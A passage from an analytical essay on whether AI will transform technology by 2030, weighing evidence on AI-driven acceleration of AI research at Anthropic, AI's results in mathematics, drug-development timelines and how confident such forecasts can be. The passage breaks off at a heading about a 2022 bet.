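However, their headline results depend less on r than one might expect. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress, and making ten requires twenty. Of the initial speed-ups they sample, 60% are above 6 times and 17% are above 20 times, which almost exactly matches the published chances of three and ten years of progress. On average, the forecast is about the same as if progress jumped to a new speed on the first day and stayed there for a year, because acceleration in some simulations roughly offsets slowing in others.

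The evidence for the initial jump is weak. Five AI researchers answered a survey about it, guessing at a situation that nobody has experienced. Their estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, but their separate estimates for each source of speed-up added up to much more. Davidson and Houlden's median is on the cautious side of these answers.

The result also depends on the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, 900 times as much labour makes research about eight times as fast if σ is 0.8, which matches their median. If σ is 0.5, research becomes only twice as fast. Software progress would then just make up for the missing growth in compute. Even with every researcher automated, AI would improve no faster overall than it has in recent years, which would clearly support the gradualists' view.

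A feedback loop that fades can still speed up progress sharply at first. With r = 0.7, λ = 1, an initial eightfold speed-up and a normal doubling time of three months (Davidson and Houlden's assumption), software efficiency doubles seven times in less than eight months, rather than the usual 21, before the pace drops back to normal. After that, progress is slower than it is today unless the company adds compute.

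In practice, companies would keep adding compute. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration. It puts the chance at about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and 80% for one in which AI also expands chip production. The hardware loops are more likely to keep going because their supply of compute isn't fixed, but each cycle takes much longer. Any rapid acceleration before the end of 2030 would therefore have to come mostly from the software loop, which has about even odds of sustaining it.

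## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The best evidence on whether the software loop has started comes from Anthropic, where METR measured how fast the company's models were improving and tried to find out why. Models can improve faster because a company hires more people, buys more chips or finds a better training method, but the loop depends on the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the speed-up that comes from using AI in research.

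### METR's study of Anthropic

METR is a donation-funded nonprofit that accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and compute, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

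The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on this figure and its other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff share this view, though they still disagree among themselves.

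METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure Lifland and colleagues use in their forecast. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, but that was for the total acceleration and was made without some newer unreleased models.

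The result depends heavily on those unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He writes that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

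METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a lack of new algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The result surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to prevent a marked acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

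### Reasons to doubt the figure

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

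Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it all together. It also concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

KSL reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's August public risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration". That makes deliberate exaggeration by Anthropic less likely, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want to look as if it were making rapid progress.

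The comparison period may be a bigger problem than the secrecy. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If its pace before October 2025 was 20% below normal for a similar company, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic was also behind its competitors for part of that time, and a company that is catching up can use methods others have already shown to work.

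The estimated speed-up also depends on when the new trend is taken to start. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 1.86-fold speed-up on Anthropic's index with one start date and a 4.28-fold speed-up with another. The post also says Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal tests.

The index also mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on ordinary work. Its performance on the two can differ widely. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

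METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, automating more research tasks may add to the acceleration, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### More money, or more help from AI?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much AI contributed, according to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026). Naam, a technology writer and investor, adds that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up.

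METR's finding about training compute rules out only one version of this explanation. Money also pays for staff, data, practice tasks for models and compute for experiments. Anthropic has had a lot more money to spend. Todd estimates its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

The two explanations may also apply to different months. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and its 80% figure is for the present. An analysis of the whole period would then show a large role for spending, even if AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

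It matters whether spending or AI is causing the acceleration, because spending can't keep accelerating for long. Anthropic's revenue would have to keep growing tenfold a year, or lenders would have to cover the difference. An acceleration caused by AI doesn't have that limit, although chips and increasingly hard problems may limit it in other ways.

### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

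In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because the polls measured individual productivity rather than the company's.

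In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. It also cited its own past research, in which people had found it hard to judge how much AI was helping them.

But even if the staff were right, progress would be less than 12 times as fast. Suppose the pace of software research rises with the square root of research labour, because experiments also need compute. Twelve times the labour then makes software research about 3.5 times as fast. Suppose also, as Davidson and Houlden do, that software normally accounts for half of AI progress and growth in compute for the other half. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, only the software half speeds up, and total progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast.

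| Gain in research labour | Pace of software research | Pace of total AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only about a fifth, and reaching the 1.9 on Anthropic's index would require an eightfold gain in labour.

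The table also gives some evidence about how tight the compute bottleneck is. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, software research could speed up at most twofold. Total progress could then never be more than 1.5 times as fast, assuming software normally accounts for half of it. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the bottleneck must be looser than that, unless software normally accounts for at least 70% of progress. This evidence is weak for now, because METR's range extends down to 1.3 and Anthropic may have been adding compute for experiments faster than before.

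### Lines of code

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

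Thomas Kwa of METR argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that the figure still implies a large gain, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and applies several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive.

In a simple version of the reasoning, a researcher's output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of the job. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by about 2.8 (the square root of eight) if coding is half the job, and by 2 (the cube root of eight) if coding is a third of it.

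Readers of Kwa's note questioned the assumption about quality. One suggested that engineers can now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Suppose coding once took half of an engineer's time and each useful result needed a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that engineers now write at least four times as much code per result, and much of the extra code may be worth little.

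The share of code that Claude writes is also hard to interpret. If output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of the code, each engineer would still be writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more generally that the fraction of work AI does is a poor measure, because having AI changes which work a company chooses to do. The same doubt applies to the 26% of Anthropic's R&D that AI was completing under only high-level supervision in August.

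An experiment could avoid these problems, but the best-known attempt has had trouble recruiting developers. METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. It began a larger trial that August. By February, METR (2026) considered the new data unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its benefit. Their refusal suggests that AI tools had become much more useful to them, but it doesn't show how much more.

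### An earlier acceleration with a different cause

Progress on benchmarks had already sped up once, before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics tests, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

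Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checked which best predicted the next six months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

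WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training.

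Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI was much less useful to researchers, so that acceleration probably came mainly from a new way of training and running models. A new method could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. If it added nine months of extra progress in one year, that year would look 1.75 times as fast as normal, and the next could return to the old pace. METR saw evidence about what caused the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted much of it, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from one-off improvements.

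### Nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI

The most detailed sceptical case is based on how well AI does the daily work of AI companies. In September, OpenAI published figures on how often its models succeeded at its own researchers' tasks, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person, and it added more figures in November. Google released similar figures with its Gemini Argon model. From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

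Task lengths estimated from benchmarks are much longer than those in AI companies' data. On METR's tests in early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of four hours, meaning that it was expected to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people four hours. Forecasters often extend the trend by assuming that the horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam finds that this method produces task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

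Part of this gap arises because METR's times are those of a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. Naam notes that METR and the AI 2027 team had both acknowledged this. Correcting for a tenfold difference still leaves a three- to fourfold gap.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by a badly worded request. Suppose an AI's chance of success halves with every ten hours of task length, but a fixed share of requests fail whatever their length.

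| Requests that fail whatever their length | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 hours |
| 10% | 1.7 hours |
| 15% | 52 minutes |
| 19% | 11 minutes |

The AI is equally good at long tasks in every row. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and he thinks the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But if his allowance is a few percentage points too small, the true horizon could be several times longer than 16 minutes.

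His argument about growth is harder to answer. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or the METR trend implied. A constant rate of bad requests wouldn't explain the slow growth, because it would lower every month's figure by the same proportion. Researchers may have given the newer models vaguer and harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, and four months is a short time. But if the pattern continues, forecasts that extend benchmark trends to months-long projects will be badly wrong.

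Naam's figures don't contradict METR's, however, because AI can speed up research a great deal without working alone for long. For example, if AI gets a job right 80% of the time, and the job would take a researcher ten minutes to do but one minute to check, the researcher spends three minutes on it on average, including the times it has to be redone, which is more than three times as fast. METR's interviewees likewise said that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does little entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

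The short horizons are therefore a stronger argument against an early superhuman AI researcher (SAR) than against the claim that AI is speeding up research now. A SAR has to carry out whole projects, including the parts that people now do between the AI's ten-minute jobs. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

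### When the help from AI began

Estimates from the first half of 2026 suggest that most of AI's contribution is recent. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 by the time of writing. Under the assumptions behind the table of labour gains, 1.6 times the labour makes total progress only about 1.13 times as fast.

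If that is roughly right, AI can't have caused most of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026, and Imas and Garicano have a good explanation for those months. METR's 80% could still be right for October. In that case, AI's contribution would have grown from almost nothing to most of the acceleration in about half a year, which fits Amodei's statement that AI began to advance much faster in the summer.

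Such a rapid rise would fit a feedback loop, but the evidence for one would then consist of a few months of data from one company, much of it secret. The acceleration is well supported, because even the bottom of the confidence interval for Anthropic's index is 1.5. AI very probably accounts for a substantial part of it by now. The figure of 1.7 is much less certain, and a range of about 1.2 to 2 seems reasonable. The evidence can't yet show whether the speed-up will keep growing, because a lasting feedback loop and a one-off gain from better coding tools would look much the same after six months.

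So far, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is compatible with the claim that systems short of superintelligence speed up progress gradually. It fits less well with ruling out transformative AI by the end of 2030. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier rate, with no further acceleration, the next four years will bring as much progress as eight years at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

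## Would faster AI research mean faster technology in general?

Better AI speeds up technology in general only if it speeds up research in other fields. The size of the speedup depends on how researchers in each field spend their time. Mathematicians mostly think, while a drug company spends most of a decade testing a drug in patients and waiting for the results.

| What holds the field back | Examples | Typical time for one test |
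|---|---|---|
| Thought and computation | Mathematics, software | Seconds to days |
| Cheap experiments | Parts of chemistry and biology | Days to weeks |
| Slow or costly physical steps | Clinical trials, factories, power plants | Years |

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI short of superintelligence can change a field abruptly, because mathematicians need almost nothing except thought, and a computer can check their results. In May 2025, AI's contributions were still modest. A team had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it had slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that one of the mathematicians thought an expert might have obtained any of these results within months.

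On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that part of an idealised fluid can reach infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked for 88 hours and used several million dollars' worth of computing. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

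The agents built on years of human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to make similar equations blow up by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but their method needed an irregular outside force. The agents found a way to do it with a smooth force, as the prize rules require. OpenAI's researchers also carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

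Scientific American reported that some experts might see the outside force as a loophole, and that nobody knew whether the proof could work without one. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge answered that question with a heavily AI-assisted proof that uses no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis shows the speed of change even more clearly, because Anthropic's Claude proved it only three months after failing to do so. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about an infinite set of numbers called zeros, and it implies that prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros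 obey it, up from 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the main problem was no closer to a solution.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude over about six weeks. Volunteers checked the proof with several independent programs, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and in October Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

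Alpöge, a prizewinning number theorist, chose the approach. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier area, and he found a substitute for the step that fails for whole numbers. Claude then worked out the decisive details. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he is not yet expert in those parts of the proof. He has not published his prompts or said how much compute he used, so outsiders can't divide the credit precisely.

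AI thus went from making small improvements to solving the most famous problem in mathematics in about 18 months, without being superintelligent. When Alpöge asked Claude to write the proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. Such rapid progress is strong evidence against the claim that AI short of superintelligence can only speed up a field gradually, because the effect on mathematics was abrupt even if the underlying ability improved smoothly.

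Famous problems make the change look bigger than it is, though. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in October, mostly with a single prompt each, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Both famous proofs also relied on promising human ideas that nobody had finished, and there may not be many more of those. Neither result has immediate practical uses. A gradualist can fairly reply that the claim is about technology, which doesn't include theorems.

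### Where discovery sped up by August

To see whether whole fields were speeding up, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), published on 14 August, they checked whether the pace had changed since January. The table gives some of their figures. (cURL and OpenSSL are widely used programs for transferring and encrypting data.)

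| What they counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws reported by Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month | 743 in July |

Discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply, though serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. By one count, the number of flaws that attackers were known to be using rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of reported flaws rose 45%. Attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public, so the gap may narrow.

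METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated, but found the acceleration hard to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture in July. Results from the autumn have since made the case for acceleration much stronger.

METR examined seven data series on algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them. For example, the chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still improving at about that rate. AI cut the record time for training a small image-recognition program by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

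The result for algorithms is surprising, because a computer can test a faster program about as easily as it can check a proof. It shows that a field may not speed up even if it needs little besides thought and computation. METR suggests that people may have spent more on looking for security flaws, that AI may be better suited to some fields, or that some records may be poor. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. If so, public records would miss much of the research that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

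A large gain in one part of a system can have little effect on the whole. Google announced that AlphaEvolve made one important part of the program that trains Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened training by only 1%. METR's data are also limited, because AI agents collected them, METR expects some mistakes to remain, and most of the year's big results came later.

Science as a whole showed little sign of speeding up by June. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers and abstracts posted online and found that papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. The fastest growth was in papers about AI. These counts would not detect an improvement in the quality of ideas, but they do not support the view that AI had already transformed research outside a few fields.

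### Drug design is faster, but trials are not

Drug development involves both fast experiments and slow ones. In the fast ones, chemists design a molecule, make it, test it and use the result to design a better one. Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the number of these rounds from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). That cuts the work from about 64 weeks to 12, making it more than five times faster, even though chemists have to make real molecules.

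Insilico Medicine reports a smaller gain for the whole design stage, from choosing a target in the body to picking a molecule ready for safety tests. Its projects take 12 to 18 months, compared with the 2.5 to 4 years it gives for traditional methods. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, points out that Insilico made this comparison itself.

Testing in people takes much longer. The times for the last four stages in the table come from Nuijten and van Gelder (2026), in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and the patient numbers come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

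| Stage | What happens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Researchers choose a target and a molecule | 2.5–4 |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people take the drug to test its safety and dose | 2.3 |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients take it to see whether it seems to work | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients help compare it with the alternative | 3.3 |
| Review | A regulator decides whether to approve it | 1.3 |

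The last four stages add up to 10.5 years. If design takes 3.25 years, the middle of Insilico's range, instant design would cut the total from 13.75 years to 10.5, or by 24%. Across that whole range, the cut is between 19% and 28%. The true figure is probably lower, since the calculation leaves out the laboratory and animal safety tests between design and phase I.

The next table shows what would happen if the later stages became faster too. The last row uses Dario Amodei's guess that AI could shorten clinical trials to one year, assumed here to mean one year for all three phases together.

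| Assumption | Design | Trials | Review | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional methods | 3.25 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 13.75 | None |
| Design as fast as Insilico's | 1.25 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 11.75 | 1.2 times |
| Instant design | 0 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 1.3 times |
| Instant design, with trials and review twice as fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.65 | 5.25 | 2.6 times |
| Instant design, with all trials done in one year | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 6 times |

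A drug that researchers start on today would reach patients by the end of 2030 only in the last row. The typical time that drugs spend in clinical development rose slightly overall, from 9.7 years in 2023 to 10 in 2025, despite a drop to 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). However, those drugs entered trials years ago, so their timelines are weak evidence of what today's AI could do.

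### Ways to shorten the physical steps

Better drug candidates would mean fewer failed trials. Nuijten and van Gelder report that a drug has a 47% chance of passing phase I, 28% for phase II, 55% for phase III and 92% for review. Multiplying these gives a 6.7% chance of passing all four stages. AI-assisted drugs from small companies have recently passed phase I 75% of the time, according to IQVIA (2026), a research company that serves the drug industry. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45% for phase II, based on limited data. With these two figures in place of the earlier ones, the overall chance rises to 17%, so the same number of candidates would produce about 2.6 times as many approved drugs.

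The evidence that AI-developed drugs do better in phase II trials is disputed. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers* cites a 2024 analysis that found no advantage. Insilico's own chief scientist says AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, mainly because too few have finished late-stage development.

A more effective drug can make individual trials shorter, though a higher success rate alone doesn't. Other things being equal, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators also grant some promising drugs accelerated approval. Nuijten and van Gelder report that these drugs, particularly those for rare diseases, finish clinical development about three years sooner.

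Simulation could help companies skip trials that would have failed. The start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials before the results were known, and it was right about five of the first six, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine. AI may also replace part of the testing itself. Sanofi says an AI-assisted analysis let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug and save at least a year.

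Companies can also do more of the work in parallel. In 2020, makers of covid-19 vaccines overlapped the phases of their trials and began manufacturing before they had results, and the first vaccines were in use within a year. Insilico's lung drug rentosertib shows how much time an ordinary trial might save. Its phase III trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should have its main results by the end of October 2029, almost 38 months later, but each of the 320 patients takes the drug for only 52 weeks. If enough hospitals took part to enrol everyone within three months, the trial could finish in about 15 months.

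Testing many different drugs at once produces more drugs, but the first of them arrives no sooner. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so running ten times as many trials of the same kind would cost about $1.4 trillion a year and require ten times as many volunteers.

Robots could make and test molecules around the clock, but this has the least evidence of the four, because companies are only beginning to connect their AI models to automated laboratories. Bristol Myers Squibb's research chief describes making that connection as the company's next step. Such laboratories would speed up design and early testing, but they wouldn't shorten the time it takes to see how a patient's disease progresses.

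The biologist Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that better drugs would not by themselves make trials quick. One example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats with unusual accuracy, so 84% of phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among patients at high risk, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

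A trial could instead measure bone density, which changes sooner than the number of fractures. Teslo reports that getting this measure approved took 12 years, mainly because of scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation. Governments could remove some of these delays without AI. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a separate review by the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that these trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States.

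### Would much better minds still have to wait?

People who expect a fast takeoff think that superintelligence would not be limited by today's pace of experiments. Scientists now spend much of their experimental time on experiments that fail or teach them little. More than nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach patients, so a superintelligence that could spot the failures in advance would avoid most of the testing. It might also find answers in existing data, much as Alpöge and Claude found a use for a method available since 1969. And it could design experiments that each settle several questions at once.

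The opposing view is that no amount of thought can supply facts that nobody has observed. Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, quoted by City News Service, says scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Teslo argues that AI can't learn to predict how drugs work in people without much more human data, which comes from trials. A superintelligence might not need this data if it could simulate a human body in enough detail, but nobody knows whether any computer could do that.

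Both sides are partly right, because some of the waiting is avoidable and some isn't. In the rentosertib trial, better organisation could remove almost two years of waiting, but not the year each patient spends on the drug, unless a shorter test would be enough. It therefore seems plausible that medicine could speed up several times, but not a hundredfold. Fields whose experiments take hours, such as parts of chemistry, could speed up much more.

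Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much. They also warn that slow physical steps delay protective technologies more than harmful ones. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect faster progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, it will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They think this would happen even if AI did not improve itself in a feedback loop and companies stopped adding compute.

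MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about the supply of research labour. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than twentyfold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total would start to grow at close to AI's rate. They say AI's contribution could still grow another millionfold within a decade if improvement slowed to half its present rate. The arithmetic is correct if "half" means that each twentyfold increase takes two years instead of one. AI's work then grows about 4.5-fold a year, and so grows a millionfold in just over nine years.

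Critics object that this comparison is unfair because it counts every gain in AI's efficiency and computing power but counts human researchers only by number, although they also get better tools and more compute each year. The objection is reasonable, but correcting for it would still leave a very large gap. Critics also doubt that the growth will last. New technologies often improve quickly at first and then slow down, and investors would probably spend less on chips if progress in algorithms faltered.

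Another objection is that MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on benchmarks as evidence that AI will soon match researchers in every important kind of thinking. In 2025, critics could add that language models had not significantly sped up any part of science. They have since significantly sped up mathematics, but this doesn't show that AI can do every kind of research.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from research labour to technology. Making a century of progress in a decade requires an average tenfold speedup, but in drug development, designing drugs instantly would on its own give only a 1.3-fold speedup. Running more trials in parallel could eventually multiply the number of new drugs, but only after the first of them had passed through the slow stages of development.

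AI researchers have been divided on how soon AI would speed up technology in general. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology would be advancing dramatically faster two years after AI matched people at every task, and an 80% chance after 30 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't require this acceleration to come before the end of 2030. Replying to criticism in 2025, one of the two said tenfold progress across all of technology was unlikely by 2030.

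## How confident can a forecast of "not within four years" be?

The obstacles described so far are good reasons to think that AI will probably not transform the world by the end of 2030. But saying that transformation by then is effectively ruled out means giving it a probability of about 1% or less. Anyone that confident should be willing to risk $99 to win $1, and should expect to be wrong about once in every hundred forecasts made with the same confidence.

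### What if the main argument is mistaken?

A forecast that strong has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a sceptic's main argument, if sound, leaves a 1% chance of transformation. The sceptic is 90% sure that it is sound, and thinks that if it isn't, the chance is 30%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

Even if a sound argument made transformation impossible, the total would still be 3%. The table gives this minimum for other assumptions.

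| Chance that the argument is mistaken | Transformation 10% likely if it is | 30% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The 30% is invented, but it lies between the probabilities Erdil and Kokotajlo gave for an intelligence explosion before 2029 in their debate for Patel.

A second argument lets a sceptic be more confident, but it adds less if both arguments would fail in the same circumstances. Suppose the shortage of chips and the slowness of adoption would each be enough to prevent transformation, and each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If those chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both arguments are wrong, and the minimum falls to 0.3%. But the two would probably fail together, because AI that could do research and run companies by 2028 would weaken both.

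The same calculation lowers confident forecasts of transformation. An argument may imply a 95% chance of transformation by 2030. If the argument has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and transformation would be 10% likely in that case, the overall chance falls to about 87%.

How large an allowance for error is reasonable depends on how often careful forecasters have been wrong about AI.

### The 2022 bet

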